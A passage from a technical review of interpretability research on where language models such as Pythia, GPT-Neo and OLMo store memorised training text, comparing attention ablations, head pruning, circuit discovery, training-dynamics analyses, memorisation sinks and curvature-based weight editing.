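Each position then attends only to itself, so in that layer nothing from the earlier words reaches the current position. The other layers still move information as usual, and all the MLPs keep working. Menta and colleagues avoided setting the attention output to zero because this shifts the values that later layers receive and can turn the output into gibberish. Their bypass adds something as well as removing something, because a head that normally attends to the attention sink now writes the current token's own value vector.

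In GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has 24 layers, bypassing a single layer from 18 to 24 sharply reduced exact reproduction of memorised text and barely changed most benchmark scores. Some of the altered models scored higher than the original on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Bypassing an early layer also stopped almost all reproduction, but it reduced benchmark accuracy to chance. When Menta and colleagues asked for a story about English-speaking unicorns, the model wrote coherent text with layer 16 or 24 bypassed, but not with an early layer bypassed. The pattern held in all six models, though bypassing one late layer had less effect in the larger ones.

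They also bypassed a quarter of the layers at once. Exact reproduction fell to nearly zero whichever quarter they chose, and bypassing the last quarter reduced benchmark performance the least.

Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in deep layers is primarily responsible for memorisation. Their results support the practical claim that skipping late attention suppresses verbatim output with little damage to other abilities, at least under greedy decoding. They are weaker evidence that the memorised text is stored in those layers, because skipping attention stopped recitation at every depth. Late layers differed only in that other abilities survived, and those abilities may need less precision than recitation. Three of the five benchmarks ask the model to choose between a few given answers, and it can still pick the right one after an ablation that would spoil a 50-token match.

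Late attention could also matter because of copying, since token heads are common in late layers. A 150-token prompt will often contain names that recur in the next 50 tokens, and failing to copy one of them is enough to break an exact match.

Menta and colleagues suggest that many layers contribute almost exclusively to memorisation, because bypassing them hardly affected scores on two reasoning benchmarks. But scores on two language benchmarks fell more, so at least some of these layers also help with ordinary text.

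They support their account with a mathematical bound. If v is a layer's normal output at the last position and v′ its output with attention bypassed, then

‖v′ − v‖ ≤ (1 + ‖W‖) · M · (1 − α) + e

Here α is the last position's attention weight on itself, M is the largest distance between that position's vector and any other position's, W is a linear approximation to the MLP, and e allows for the error in that approximation. If the last position attends only to itself, α is 1 and the bypass changes almost nothing. The next layer can amplify the difference by a factor of up to (1 + ‖W‖)(1 + α), plus approximation error, where W and α are now that layer's own. Menta and colleagues infer that bypassing earlier layers does more damage.

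The bounds are upper limits on the damage, so they allow an early bypass to do more damage than a late one but don't show that it will. At best, they help to explain why early bypasses wreck the model. Because they apply equally to all text, they don't explain why late bypasses would affect memorised passages in particular.

### Pruning heads that a benchmark doesn't need

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, chose heads to remove without looking at memorised text. They gave every attention head a gate that was either open or closed and froze all the model's weights. They then trained the gates on a benchmark to minimise

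max(0, L_gated − L_original) + 0.0001 · Σ σ(g)

L is the model's loss on the benchmark, g is a gate's adjustable setting, and σ(g) lies between 0 and 1. A gate is closed when σ(g) is 0.5 or below. The first term penalises any increase in loss, and the second favours closing gates. After 1,000 steps, they took the best configuration found and removed the heads whose gates were closed in it.

The table gives the results for gates trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 32-token prompts and continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The random removals took out the same number of heads, and their results are averaged over five attempts.

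| Model | Heads removed | Memorised passages, before and after | WikiText perplexity, before and after | After random removal: passages, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540, 473 | 10.08, 9.16 | 330, 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000, 2,875 | 7.56, 7.32 | 4,326, 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000, 3,500 | 6.90, 6.73 | 4,751, 17.20 |

Random removal also stopped most recitation, but it made the models far worse at predicting Wikipedia text (WikiText). In the two Pythia models, the trained gates left fewer memorised passages than random removal did, and the models remained much better on WikiText. That advantage mostly disappeared with 50-token passages.

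Gates trained on LAMBADA selected different heads and removed fewer. The count of memorised passages still fell, to 1,133 in GPT-2 XL and to about 7,000 in each Pythia model. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across attention rather than confined to a few heads. They don't break down the removed heads by layer, so their results don't show whether late heads matter more than early ones. One control also seems to contain an error, because the random-removal counts for GPT-2 XL are identical in the two experiments even though one removed 729 heads and the other 558.

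A bigger problem is that each pruned model was scored only on the benchmark used to select its heads. The gates were trained and tested on different articles, but all were from Wikipedia. Heads that are useless for Wikipedia might be essential for code, which Pythia often memorises. Removing them would then stop the model from reciting code by making it worse at code in general. A test on unmemorised programs would show whether this happened.

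Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro have some evidence that the effect of pruning was selective. They measured the gap between the two highest logits as the models generated text. In Pythia-2.8B, pruning cut the gap from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised passages, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on others. GPT-2 XL showed a similar difference. However, the gap on unmemorised passages was small to begin with, so it could not fall as far, and the gap can stay the same while the output gets worse. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a comparison with unmemorised text that is equally predictable.

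The proposed explanation is that memorised text makes many heads concentrate on the same position, which lets the model retrieve exact tokens. In Pythia-2.8B before pruning, heads put more than 95 per cent of their attention on one position 1.40 times as often for memorised text as for other text. In GPT-2 XL, the ratio was 1.76. Pruning reduced the ratios to 1.22 and 1.32 respectively. The explanation is plausible, but a head would also count as concentrated if it attended mainly to the attention sink or copied a repeated word, and these measurements don't distinguish those cases from retrieval.

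### Starting a passage and keeping it going

A model may need different parts to begin a memorised passage and to continue it. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for both sets of parts in GPT-Neo-125M. They found 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could complete perfectly for 50 tokens, then shortened each prompt until the model's output diverged from the memorised text.

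The starting task used prompts that were one token short of triggering the memorised passage. After "Kim Woon-sung is a South Korean fencer", the memorised text has a full stop, but the model predicted "who". The paired prompt was a similar sentence about a sprinter, after which the model did predict a full stop. The continuing task added one more word to the same prompt. After "Pakistani", adding the memorised word "field" led the model to predict "hockey", while adding the model's own prediction, "politician", led it to predict "who".

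Lasy and colleagues then searched for a *circuit*, a small set of connections between heads and MLPs that accounts for the difference between paired prompts. They used gradients to estimate the effect of copying each connection's activity from one prompt into the other, and kept the smallest set that reproduced at least 85 per cent of the effect of copying everything. The circuit had 141 connections for the starting task, 0.43 per cent of the total, and 14 for the continuing task.

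The starting circuit also worked on the continuing task. Copying activity from the diverging prompt into its 141 connections reduced the share of correct memorised tokens from 97 to 13 per cent, the same as copying everything. The continuing circuit, with 14 connections, had much less effect on the starting task. Copying activity into it moved the logit difference between the memorised token and the model's preferred one from −1.4 to 1.0, while copying everything moved it to 4.3. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the parts that start a passage can also continue it, but that those used only for continuing can't start it.

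The circuits were better at stopping recitation than at restoring it. On web text from outside Wikipedia, using the 14 connections to stop recitation cut the share of correct memorised tokens from 91 to 4 per cent. Using them to restore it raised the share only from 5 to 24 per cent, and the larger circuit raised it to 47 per cent.

The 14 connections probably have little to do with memory. The paired prompts end in different words, and any model must use the last word, such as "field" or "politician", to predict the next one. A circuit that only carried the last word to the output would pass the continuing test. It would also work on code and web pages, as this one did, and it would fail to start a passage. Running the same search on unmemorised sentences would show whether the circuit is specific to recitation. The starting circuit may likewise partly reflect a general choice between ending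 a sentence and adding "who".

The results also depended heavily on the paired prompts. When Lasy and colleagues used zeros or average activity instead of the copied activity, the smaller circuit's measured accuracies fell to 0.15 per cent or less, which suggests general damage.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger starts recitation, while the text is stored more diffusely. They use this to explain why recitation was easy to disrupt in their experiments, although earlier researchers had found memorised passages hard to alter by changing weights. If they are right, ablation will tend to reveal triggers, and a model could lose its ability to recite a passage while still holding most of it. They compare the trigger and the stored text by number of connections, not by depth, so their comparison doesn't show whether the trigger is in early or late layers.

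### Guessed and recalled text

The conflict over layers may also arise because models reproduce different kinds of text in different ways. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) divides the passages that Pythia completes verbatim into two groups. *Guess* contains passages where the prompt determines at least about half of the continuation, for example because the continuation repeats a pattern. *Recall* contains the rest.

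Dentan and colleagues arrived at this split by training image-recognition networks to tell groups of passages apart using only tables of attention weights. Each input covered the 64 tokens of a passage and had one table per layer, formed by taking the maximum or average over that layer's heads. They compared 54 ways of grouping the passages and judged each by the F1 score of its worst-recognised group. F1 has a maximum of 100 and is lowered by both missed and false classifications. The split into Guess, Recall and unmemorised text scored 89.0. An earlier scheme, which also separated passages with more than five copies in the training data, scored 64.7.

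Dentan and colleagues describe recalled text as the product of heavy duplication, but their definition of Recall doesn't include the number of copies. Their two best schemes did not use duplication. The researchers take this to mean that duplication makes memorisation more likely without creating a different attention mechanism.

They then looked for the layers that the networks relied on. For each passage, they used gradients to find which attention weights could favour the correct group over the others, then multiplied those gradients by the attention weights themselves. In Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, the evidence for Guess peaked at layer 6, where attention linked the continuation to matching parts of the prompt. The evidence for Recall peaked at the last layer, where each token attended to the few tokens just before it. The evidence for unmemorised text peaked in the middle layers.

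Dentan and colleagues use this to reconcile the earlier findings. One earlier study had linked memorisation to a head in a low layer, but 54 per cent of its passages were code, which is often guessable. Menta and colleagues could suppress recitation by bypassing late attention because recalled text depends on it, while ordinary text depends more on the middle layers. To explain why the connections are so short, Dentan and colleagues draw on Huang and colleagues' finding that certain tokens in the prompt act as triggers, which encode only some of the upcoming words. The late layers would then fill the gaps from the immediate context.

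The split between guessable and other text is useful even if the rest of this account is wrong, because an exact match doesn't distinguish the two. The claim that recall happens in late layers is less certain. The networks learned to tell the groups apart by their attention patterns, but the differences in those patterns may be a result of recall rather than a cause. The hidden state may already favour the memorised word by the last layers, and attention there could differ for that reason. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs.

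### Checking the split against the ablations

Menta and colleagues found that models reproduced almost none of their memorised passages when attention was bypassed in the last quarter of the layers. If guessed text depends on low layers and recalled text on high ones, many guessed passages should have survived. The Pythia passages probably included many guessable ones, because much of what Pythia memorises is structured text, so late attention seems necessary for at least some guessed text too. However, removing a quarter of a model's attention could have broken the guessed passages by damaging the model generally. Bypassing attention in a single late layer left more passages intact, especially in the larger models, and sorting those passages into Guess and Recall would be a better check.

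The opposite prediction is that switching off a low-layer head should have little effect on text that a model can't guess. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They filtered out code and repeating patterns, and kept 64 memorised passages that mostly read as ordinary English. Half had appeared more than five times in the training data and half no more than five. Most of the 64 should count as recalled under Dentan and colleagues' definition.

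In Pythia-1B, setting the parameters of one first-layer attention head to zero left only six of the 64 passages intact, five of them from the more heavily duplicated half. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that recall depends only on late layers. It supports the view that duplication doesn't create a separate mechanism, since most passages in both halves were disrupted.

The first-layer head may not store any of the passages. First-layer attention can help to assemble words from their pieces, so removing the head could disrupt how the model processes its prompt and make it less likely to recall what follows. Removing the head also raised the loss on unmemorised passages by about 0.25, a 28 per cent increase in perplexity. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. Dentan and colleagues studied only models above that size, so the split might hold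 in those models but not in smaller ones.

Switching off individual parameters did less damage to the model's predictions on other text. Eichin and colleagues used their analysis of training to rank parameters by how much they had helped the model learn the 64 passages. Setting about two in every 100,000 of Pythia-1B's internal parameters to zero stopped the model from reproducing any of the passages, and the smaller interventions raised the loss on other text by less than 0.1. Most of these parameters were in attention layers, particularly the lower ones. This is better evidence that low layers hold something specific to memorised text than the single-head result was. But the parameters were chosen and tested on the same passages, so it isn't clear whether the model could still have reproduced other memorised passages.

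The neuron tests on idioms and the head tests across model families also pointed to early or early-to-middle layers. In the head tests, Chen and colleagues found that important heads were distributed across layers similarly within a model family but differently between families, so a result from Pythia may not carry over to OLMo or StarCoder.

The ablations fit a looser version of the split, in which guessed and recalled text both depend on early layers to process the prompt and late attention to produce the exact words. Dentan and colleagues suggest applying Menta and colleagues' bypass to guessed and recalled passages separately. Adding unmemorised passages that are just as predictable would show whether late attention has a role specific to recall or is needed for any long, exact continuation.

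## Tracing where training writes memorised text

Ablation shows which parts of a trained model are necessary for reciting a passage. Researchers can also look for the stored text by examining training, which is when the passage was stored in the weights. The belief that networks memorise in their last layers comes from work of this kind on image classifiers. In language models, most of the evidence from training points to lower layers, but one of the main methods behind that evidence did poorly when researchers tested it on a case with a known answer.

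### Wrong labels in image classifiers

A network can learn to label a photograph of a cat "dog" only by memorising the label, because the rest of the data contradicts it. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, trained image classifiers on data with some of the labels shuffled and measured how well the internal vectors at each layer separated the classes. After a network had learned the wrong labels, its early layers still grouped the mislabelled images by their true class. Grouping by the wrong label appeared abruptly in the last layers. When the researchers reset just the last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training, accuracy on new images returned to more than 90 per cent of its best level.

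Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, reached a similar view using *prediction depth*, the earliest layer at which a nearest-neighbour comparison of internal vectors gives the image's label. For mislabelled images, the comparison gave the label only in the last few layers. Like the logit lens, both measures show where an answer becomes readable, so they can miss an earlier layer that already distinguishes the image from others but doesn't yet express its label.

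Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, challenged the belief with networks trained on data in which 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. They reset one layer to its untrained state, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the memorised wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce them. If the wrong labels disappear, however, the test doesn't show that the reset layer stored them, because retraining may have given that layer weights that no longer fit the rest of the network.

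Maini and colleagues also counted how many neurons they had to switch off to change the network's answer. The average was 5.1 for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one, and the neurons were scattered across layers. This is evidence against storage in the last layers alone. It doesn't directly contradict the earlier resetting experiment, which used a different network and measured accuracy on new images rather than recall of the wrong labels.

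### Wrong labels in text classification

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, ran a similar test on language models. They took four models with 12 layers each (BERT-base, OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M) and trained each further on 12 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, with 15 per cent of the labels wrong. They looked for the memorised labels in four ways:

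- retraining some layers on correctly labelled examples
- swapping layers with those of a model that had seen only correct labels
- measuring which layers would have to change most for the model to forget the wrong labels, using gradients
- training probes to tell mislabelled examples from the rest

They first checked these methods on models in which they had let the mislabelled task change only two neighbouring layers, so they knew the right answer. Retraining and swapping nearly always picked out one of the two. Gradients and probes did so only slightly more than 60 per cent of the time, and in Pythia the gradients were barely better than chance. The check somewhat favours retraining and swapping because, like the check, they treat layers as separate units. The weak result for gradients still matters because much of the work on memorised passages relies on them.

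When training on the mislabelled task could change every layer, the memorised labels were spread across many layers. Changing any single layer usually removed less than 15 per cent of them, and in the two cases that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, removing them all required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Early layers mattered more on average. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped the model from giving the wrong labels in every task, while replacing the top six did so in only a few. In a larger, 24-layer model, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

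This need not mean that the early layers stored more. Dankers and Titov found that the hidden states of mislabelled examples moved gradually from their true class towards the wrong one, starting in the first layers, so an early intervention can stop this shift before it has gone far. Later layers also contributed more to memorisation on tasks where the model did better on new examples, so the older belief isn't wrong for every task.

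A wrong label also conflicts with what the model has learned from other examples, whereas a memorised passage of prose mostly shares its grammar and vocabulary with the rest of the training data.

### Gradients on memorised passages

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) used gradients to study memorised passages in GPT-Neo-125M. They found 442 passages of 100 tokens whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first. For comparison, they used passages where the model got at most ten tokens right before its first mistake. They computed the gradient of the loss on the second half and recorded its largest value in each attention and MLP matrix.

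The size of these gradients depends partly on how confident the model already is. If the correct token i has probability p and logit ℓᵢ, the gradient of its loss with respect to a weight θ is

∂L/∂θ = −(1 − p) · (∂ℓᵢ/∂θ − m)

where m is the average of the same derivative for all other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. At p = 0.99 the first factor is 0.01, which shrinks the gradient in every layer equally. Gradients should therefore be smaller overall on memorised text, and Stoehr and colleagues found that they were. What can be compared between the two kinds of text is how the gradient is distributed over layers, and on memorised passages more of it fell in the lower layers. The paper is inconsistent about absolute sizes, since its abstract describes the lower-layer gradients as larger for memorised text and one figure caption describes them as smaller.

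The researchers then computed gradients for an objective that made a memorised passage less likely while leaving the model's predictions on other text unchanged. The largest gradient was in the value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1, counting from 0. This head attends mainly to rare tokens, such as "Washington" and "Subscribe". Rare words early in a prompt can strongly affect recall. In one passage, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation, shortened the exact match by 45 tokens.

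Updating only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients removed more of the memorised text than updating all the weights, and did less harm to the model's output on other passages. Updating a random 0.1 per cent didn't work. The gradients therefore identify weights that are effective to change, but these weights may not store the text. For example, a head that attends to rare words could help the model recognise the passage while other weights supply the words that follow.

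The paper's experiments with copied activations pointed to other components, but its search excluded the embedding and unembedding matrices, so it couldn't have implicated either. Later tests in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* suggest that the 0.1 per cent update left much of the text in place. The updated model reproduced an average of 23 tokens of a passage from the original prompts. When about a thousand longer, shorter or shifted versions of each prompt were tried, the best match averaged 36 tokens. Part of the increase comes from the number of attempts, and some of the longer prompts included the start of the continuation, but a model that had lost the passage should not have reproduced so much of it.

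### Twin models with and without a passage

These comparisons are between memorised passages and different text, so the two groups could differ in ways unrelated to memory. Huang and colleagues avoided this by varying the training. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on the same data, except that for one copy they replaced some of the data with passages published after Pythia's training data was assembled. The other copy shows what the model would have done without seeing those passages.

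The experiments suggest that ordinary memorisation needs repetition. After a single exposure to a passage in a batch of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it, or about five when the passage's tokens were shuffled. Larger batches reduced the figure for normal text, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024.

The comparison of internal vectors used the 160-million-parameter version, which has 12 layers, and about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised sequences. The twin that was not trained on the sequences predicted about 25 per cent of these tokens correctly, so predicting those "memorised" tokens did not require memory of the sequence. The share may be higher for ordinary prose, because some of the sequences were shuffled and so hard to predict.

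The researchers set these tokens aside and copied internal vectors for the rest from the trained twin into the untrained one. When they copied the hidden state after the last layer, the untrained twin produced the memorised token 85 per cent of the time. They intended this as a check that the two models were compatible, but it also shows that the untrained twin's unembedding matrix could usually turn the hidden state into the right token, even though it had not been trained on the passage. Most of what the trained twin had learned about the passage must therefore already have been in that hidden state.

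To see which layers had learned something new, Huang and colleagues measured how well an MLP in the untrained twin could stand in for the same MLP in the trained one. For each layer they computed

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Each p is the share of cases in which the untrained twin produces the memorised token. For p_out, the researchers copied the MLP's output from the trained twin, along with the rest of the residual stream at that layer. For p_in, they copied only the MLP's input and ran it through the untrained twin's MLP. For p_none, the MLP received nothing from the trained twin. If p_out, p_in and p_none were 50, 30 and 10 per cent, R would be 0.5, so the untrained MLP would have had half the effect of the trained one. They used an equivalent measure for attention.

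R was above 0.5 for most layers. It fell to about 0.3 for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4 (counting from 0), and Huang and colleagues infer that these components probably store memorised information. None of them is in the last quarter of the model. This is better evidence for storage in lower layers than the gradients are, because it compares weights trained on a passage with weights that weren't. But a value slightly above 0.5 doesn't rule out that late layers learned something about the passage, and the result comes from one small model.

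Copying vectors at a single layer could make the untrained twin produce the next one or two tokens of a passage, but almost never four in a row, so no single hidden state seems to carry the whole text. In another test, a model memorised passages even with its attention heads frozen. A model may therefore store none of a passage in its attention heads and still need them to recite it, which could explain why bypassing late attention stops recitation.

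### How Pythia learns and forgets passages

Eichin and colleagues, in their September 2026 study, traced learning over the whole of Pythia's training. Their method splits the change in a passage's loss at each training step into contributions from different parts of the weight update. One part comes from each training sequence in the batch. Another comes from *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If u is one part of the update, its contribution to the change in loss on passage x is

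−Φ(x)·u = −‖Φ(x)‖ ‖u‖ cos(Φ(x), u)

Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. Because of this averaging, the contributions sum exactly to the change in loss, even for a large step, where an ordinary gradient would give only an approximation. The formula has three factors: how sensitive the passage is to changes in the weights, how large the update is, and how well the update aligns with the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the sensitivity is 2 and the passage's own update has length 0.01 and a cosine of 0.3. The loss on the passage then falls by 0.006. If later updates from other text have the same length and a cosine of −0.03, each raises the loss by 0.0006, so ten of them cancel the gain.

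Eichin and colleagues studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, concentrating on the 1-billion-parameter model. They called memorised passages *recited* if the training data contained more than five copies and *recollected* otherwise. Two control groups consisted of passages that had similar numbers of copies but that the model could not reproduce. Each group had 32 passages.

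The public Pythia checkpoints don't include the optimiser state, so the researchers simulated an update at each one with the passages added to a fresh batch. They left out momentum, the part of an update carried over from earlier steps. Their figures therefore estimate what a passage would have contributed at that point in training, rather than the effect of the copies actually in the training data.

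The model's loss on memorised passages fell below its loss on the controls within the first 1 per cent of training, by step 256 for recited passages and by step 1,000 for recollected ones. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80 per cent of the tokens in memorised passages. Its score on a basic grammar test levelled off at around the same point, so it was learning individual passages and general English at the same time.

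The groups differed mainly in alignment:

| Passages | Exact copies | Alignment with own update | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | more than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | increasingly negative |
| Recollected | up to 5 | about 0.25 | near zero |
| Not memorised | either | about 0.18 | near zero |

Eichin and colleagues infer that training on other text keeps overwriting recited passages, which is why the model must be trained on them many times. Recollected passages seem to occupy directions in the weights that training on other text hardly changes, so a few copies are enough.

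With plain gradient descent and very small steps, the figures for a passage's own update would all be close to 1, because the update would point along the passage's own gradient. They are lower mainly because Pythia's optimiser rescales each weight's gradient according to its recent history. Rescaling leaves the direction of a gradient such as (1, 0) unchanged, but can turn (1, 1) into (1, 10), which lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.77. Higher alignment might therefore mean that a memorised passage's gradient is concentrated on fewer weights. Still, adding the measurements to the loss raised a classifier's accuracy at identifying memorised passages from 84.4 to 90.6 per cent at step 10,000.

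Near-copies in the training data are another possible explanation for recollected text. Eichin and colleagues counted only exact copies of a 32-token continuation, so their count excludes near-copies. Huang and colleagues read the rarest sequences that Pythia-6.9B appeared to have memorised and classed 54 per cent as filled-in templates and 21 per cent as variants of other text in the training data. If recollected passages have many near-copies, training on those would help to preserve them, and alignment with other text would not be strongly negative.

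### Lower layers in learning and forgetting

In the 16-layer, 1-billion-parameter model, memorised passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers throughout training. Their alignment with their own updates was also highest there. The MLPs contributed most to this alignment, roughly twice as much as in the control groups. Forgetting was also concentrated in the lower layers, as the updates that worked against recited passages acted mainly in layers 0 to 3. These opposing effects were weaker in larger models, which may help explain why those models memorise more.

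So the layers where a passage's updates have the most effect are also those where updates from other text erase it most. That is hard to reconcile with the passage being stored only in late layers. But a large contribution during training doesn't prove that a weight stores the passage. The input embeddings received the largest updates, yet when the researchers set the most influential embedding weights to zero, predictions on other text got worse at the same rate as recitation. They concluded that the embeddings' large contribution was a by-product of training.

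The MLP result warrants similar caution, because most of the weights whose removal stopped recitation were in attention layers. Both findings could be true if MLPs hold a passage across many weights with small individual effects, while a few attention weights help the model recognise it. This would also fit the rare-word head in GPT-Neo and the first-layer head that smaller Pythia models needed for recitation. Testing it would require removing matched amounts of lower-layer MLP and attention weights separately, then trying several prompts for each passage.

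### Confining memorised text by design

The methods so far, like those based on the curvature of the loss, search for memorised text after training without constraints on where it is stored. Another option is to decide before training where the text should go. Maini and colleagues first tried this with image classifiers. During training, they kept some neurons active for every image and reserved others for particular images. They then switched off the reserved neurons in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The share of wrong training labels that the network reproduced fell from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9 to 90.8 per cent, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent.

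Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, adapted the idea to language models. To show why it might be needed, they first trained a model with 344 million parameters on short children's stories, repeating 100 of the stories 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They tried two standard methods for finding the neurons responsible for memorisation after training. One worked well on the random strings, but neither could cleanly remove the ordinary stories, apparently because the model used the same neurons for the repeated stories and for language in general.

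A simple way to separate memorisation from general ability is to let repeated text update only one set of neurons (the memorisation neurons) and all other text only another (the general neurons). This failed for two reasons. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated text, so the model got worse at predicting new stories. Removing the memorisation neurons made it worse still, because the general neurons had learned to work with them switched on.

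*Memorisation sinks* instead split the neurons in every MLP layer into two groups. About 70 per cent are active for all text, and the rest form a pool. Each training sequence has an identifier that switches on the same 30 per cent of the pool every time the sequence appears. All the active neurons learn from the sequence. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool.

The design relies on forgetting. Suppose each of 100 repetitions adds 1 to the right token's logit through a group of neurons, and each of 10,000 other sequences subtracts 0.009 whenever those neurons are active. The shared neurons are always active, so their contribution ends at 100 − 90 = 10. The sequence's sink neurons are active for only 30 per cent of the other sequences, so their contribution ends at 100 − 27 = 73. The researchers' proof follows the same reasoning in a simplified model with one trainable layer.

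In the experiment with stories, switching off the pool raised the loss on repeated stories to about two thirds of the loss in a model that hadn't memorised them. The model still predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on general web text plus some repeated stories. After normal training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of that gap. The method still worked when 10 per cent of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but not when half of them did.

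The storage of memorised text can therefore be partly confined by design, at least in models of this size. Up to half of the gap remained in the larger models, so the shared weights still held some of what these models learned from the repeated stories. That could include general knowledge of how such stories go as well as their exact words. The tests measured loss and didn't include determined attempts to extract the text.

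The sinks also don't show which layers an ordinary model uses to store memorised text, because the researchers put them in every MLP layer and switched them all off together. Switching them off only in the early layers, and then only in the late ones, would show how a model spreads a passage across its layers when every layer has room for it.

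## Weight directions that memorised text uses more than other text

Memorised text might depend on its own directions in the weights even in an ordinary model, which, unlike a model with memorisation sinks, has no neurons reserved for repeated text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for such directions and removed them from three of the later layers of OLMo 2 7B. The model then reproduced only about 3 per cent of the web passages it had memorised. It also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, which suggests that the directions weren't specific to memorised text.

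### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

The method relies on *loss curvature*, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes along a direction in the weights. Where the slope is zero, moving a distance t along a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½ct². A step of 0.1 raises it by about 0.5 if the curvature is 100 and by about 0.005 if the curvature is 1. Researchers call high-curvature directions sharp and low-curvature ones flat.

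A direction can be sharp for one passage and flat for a whole collection. Suppose 1,000 passages all depend on a shared direction with curvature 1, and one memorised passage also depends on a private direction with curvature 100. Averaged over the collection, the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, but the private one has a curvature of only 0.1. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, express this as

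F = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N) / N

where each term, the *Fisher information* for one example, measures how sharply the model's predictions on that example change as the weights move. Merullo and colleagues write that private directions "largely cancel" in the average, but these terms are never negative, so it is more accurate to say that averaging dilutes them. It dilutes anything that few texts need, including rare skills.

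Bernstein and colleagues tested the argument on small image classifiers that had memorised either random-noise images or wrong labels. In the first layer, ordinary images contributed most to the sharp directions and noise images most to the flat ones, as the argument predicts. But correctly and wrongly labelled images contributed in the same proportion throughout. Noise images also shared some directions with one another. Removing the nine sharpest directions for a single noise image cut accuracy on the noise images as a group from 100 to 75.6 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary training images stayed at 100.

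Most of the evidence that memorised examples are individually sharp also comes from images. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, mislabelled 1 per cent of a set of handwritten digits and found that curvature separated these images from the rest almost perfectly. However, they measured curvature with respect to the pixels rather than the weights, and averaged it over training. For language models, Eichin and colleagues found that memorised passages with more than five copies in Pythia's training data were the most sensitive to weight changes, while those with fewer copies weren't unusually sensitive. Their measure was based on slope, so it doesn't test curvature directly.

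Memorised text may also contribute little to the average because the model's predictions on it are confident. Fisher information, like the gradients that Stoehr and colleagues measured, shrinks as the next-token prediction becomes more certain. The loss on a confidently predicted passage can therefore look flat even along weight directions that the prediction depends on, whether or not the model memorised the passage.

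### From activations and gradients to a mask

Each feed-forward block in OLMo 2 has three weight matrices. The gate and up matrices together determine how strongly each neuron fires, and the down matrix holds the neurons' output vectors. Measuring the curvature of even one matrix directly is impractical. In GPT-2 small, the matrix that feeds a layer's neurons has about 2.4 million weights (768 × 3,072), and a full table of their curvatures would have 5.6 trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called *K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which for the same matrix would need two tables with about 10 million entries in total.

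They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of its training mix. At each position they recorded the vector x entering a weight matrix and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the vector leaving it. To compute the loss, they drew the target token from the model's own predictions instead of using the real next token. They then averaged over positions:

A = average of xxᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

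These are the activation and gradient covariances (strictly, uncentred covariances, because the mean isn't subtracted). Each matrix has perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue. For A, the eigenvalue μ is the average squared size of the inputs along the eigenvector v. For G, the eigenvalue λ is the average squared size of the gradients along the eigenvector u. Together, v and u define one component of the weight matrix. This component reads its input along v and writes its output along u. K-FAC treats the inputs and gradients as independent, so it estimates the component's curvature as the product λμ. Merullo and colleagues call this product its *curvature mass*.

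The edit ranks the pairs by mass and keeps them from the top down until they account for a chosen share of the total. Suppose the gradient eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and the activation eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so that the total mass is 20:

| Gradient eigenvalue | Activation eigenvalue | Mass | Running share of total | Kept at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 60% | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 80% | yes |
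| 1 | 3 | 3 | 95% | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | no |

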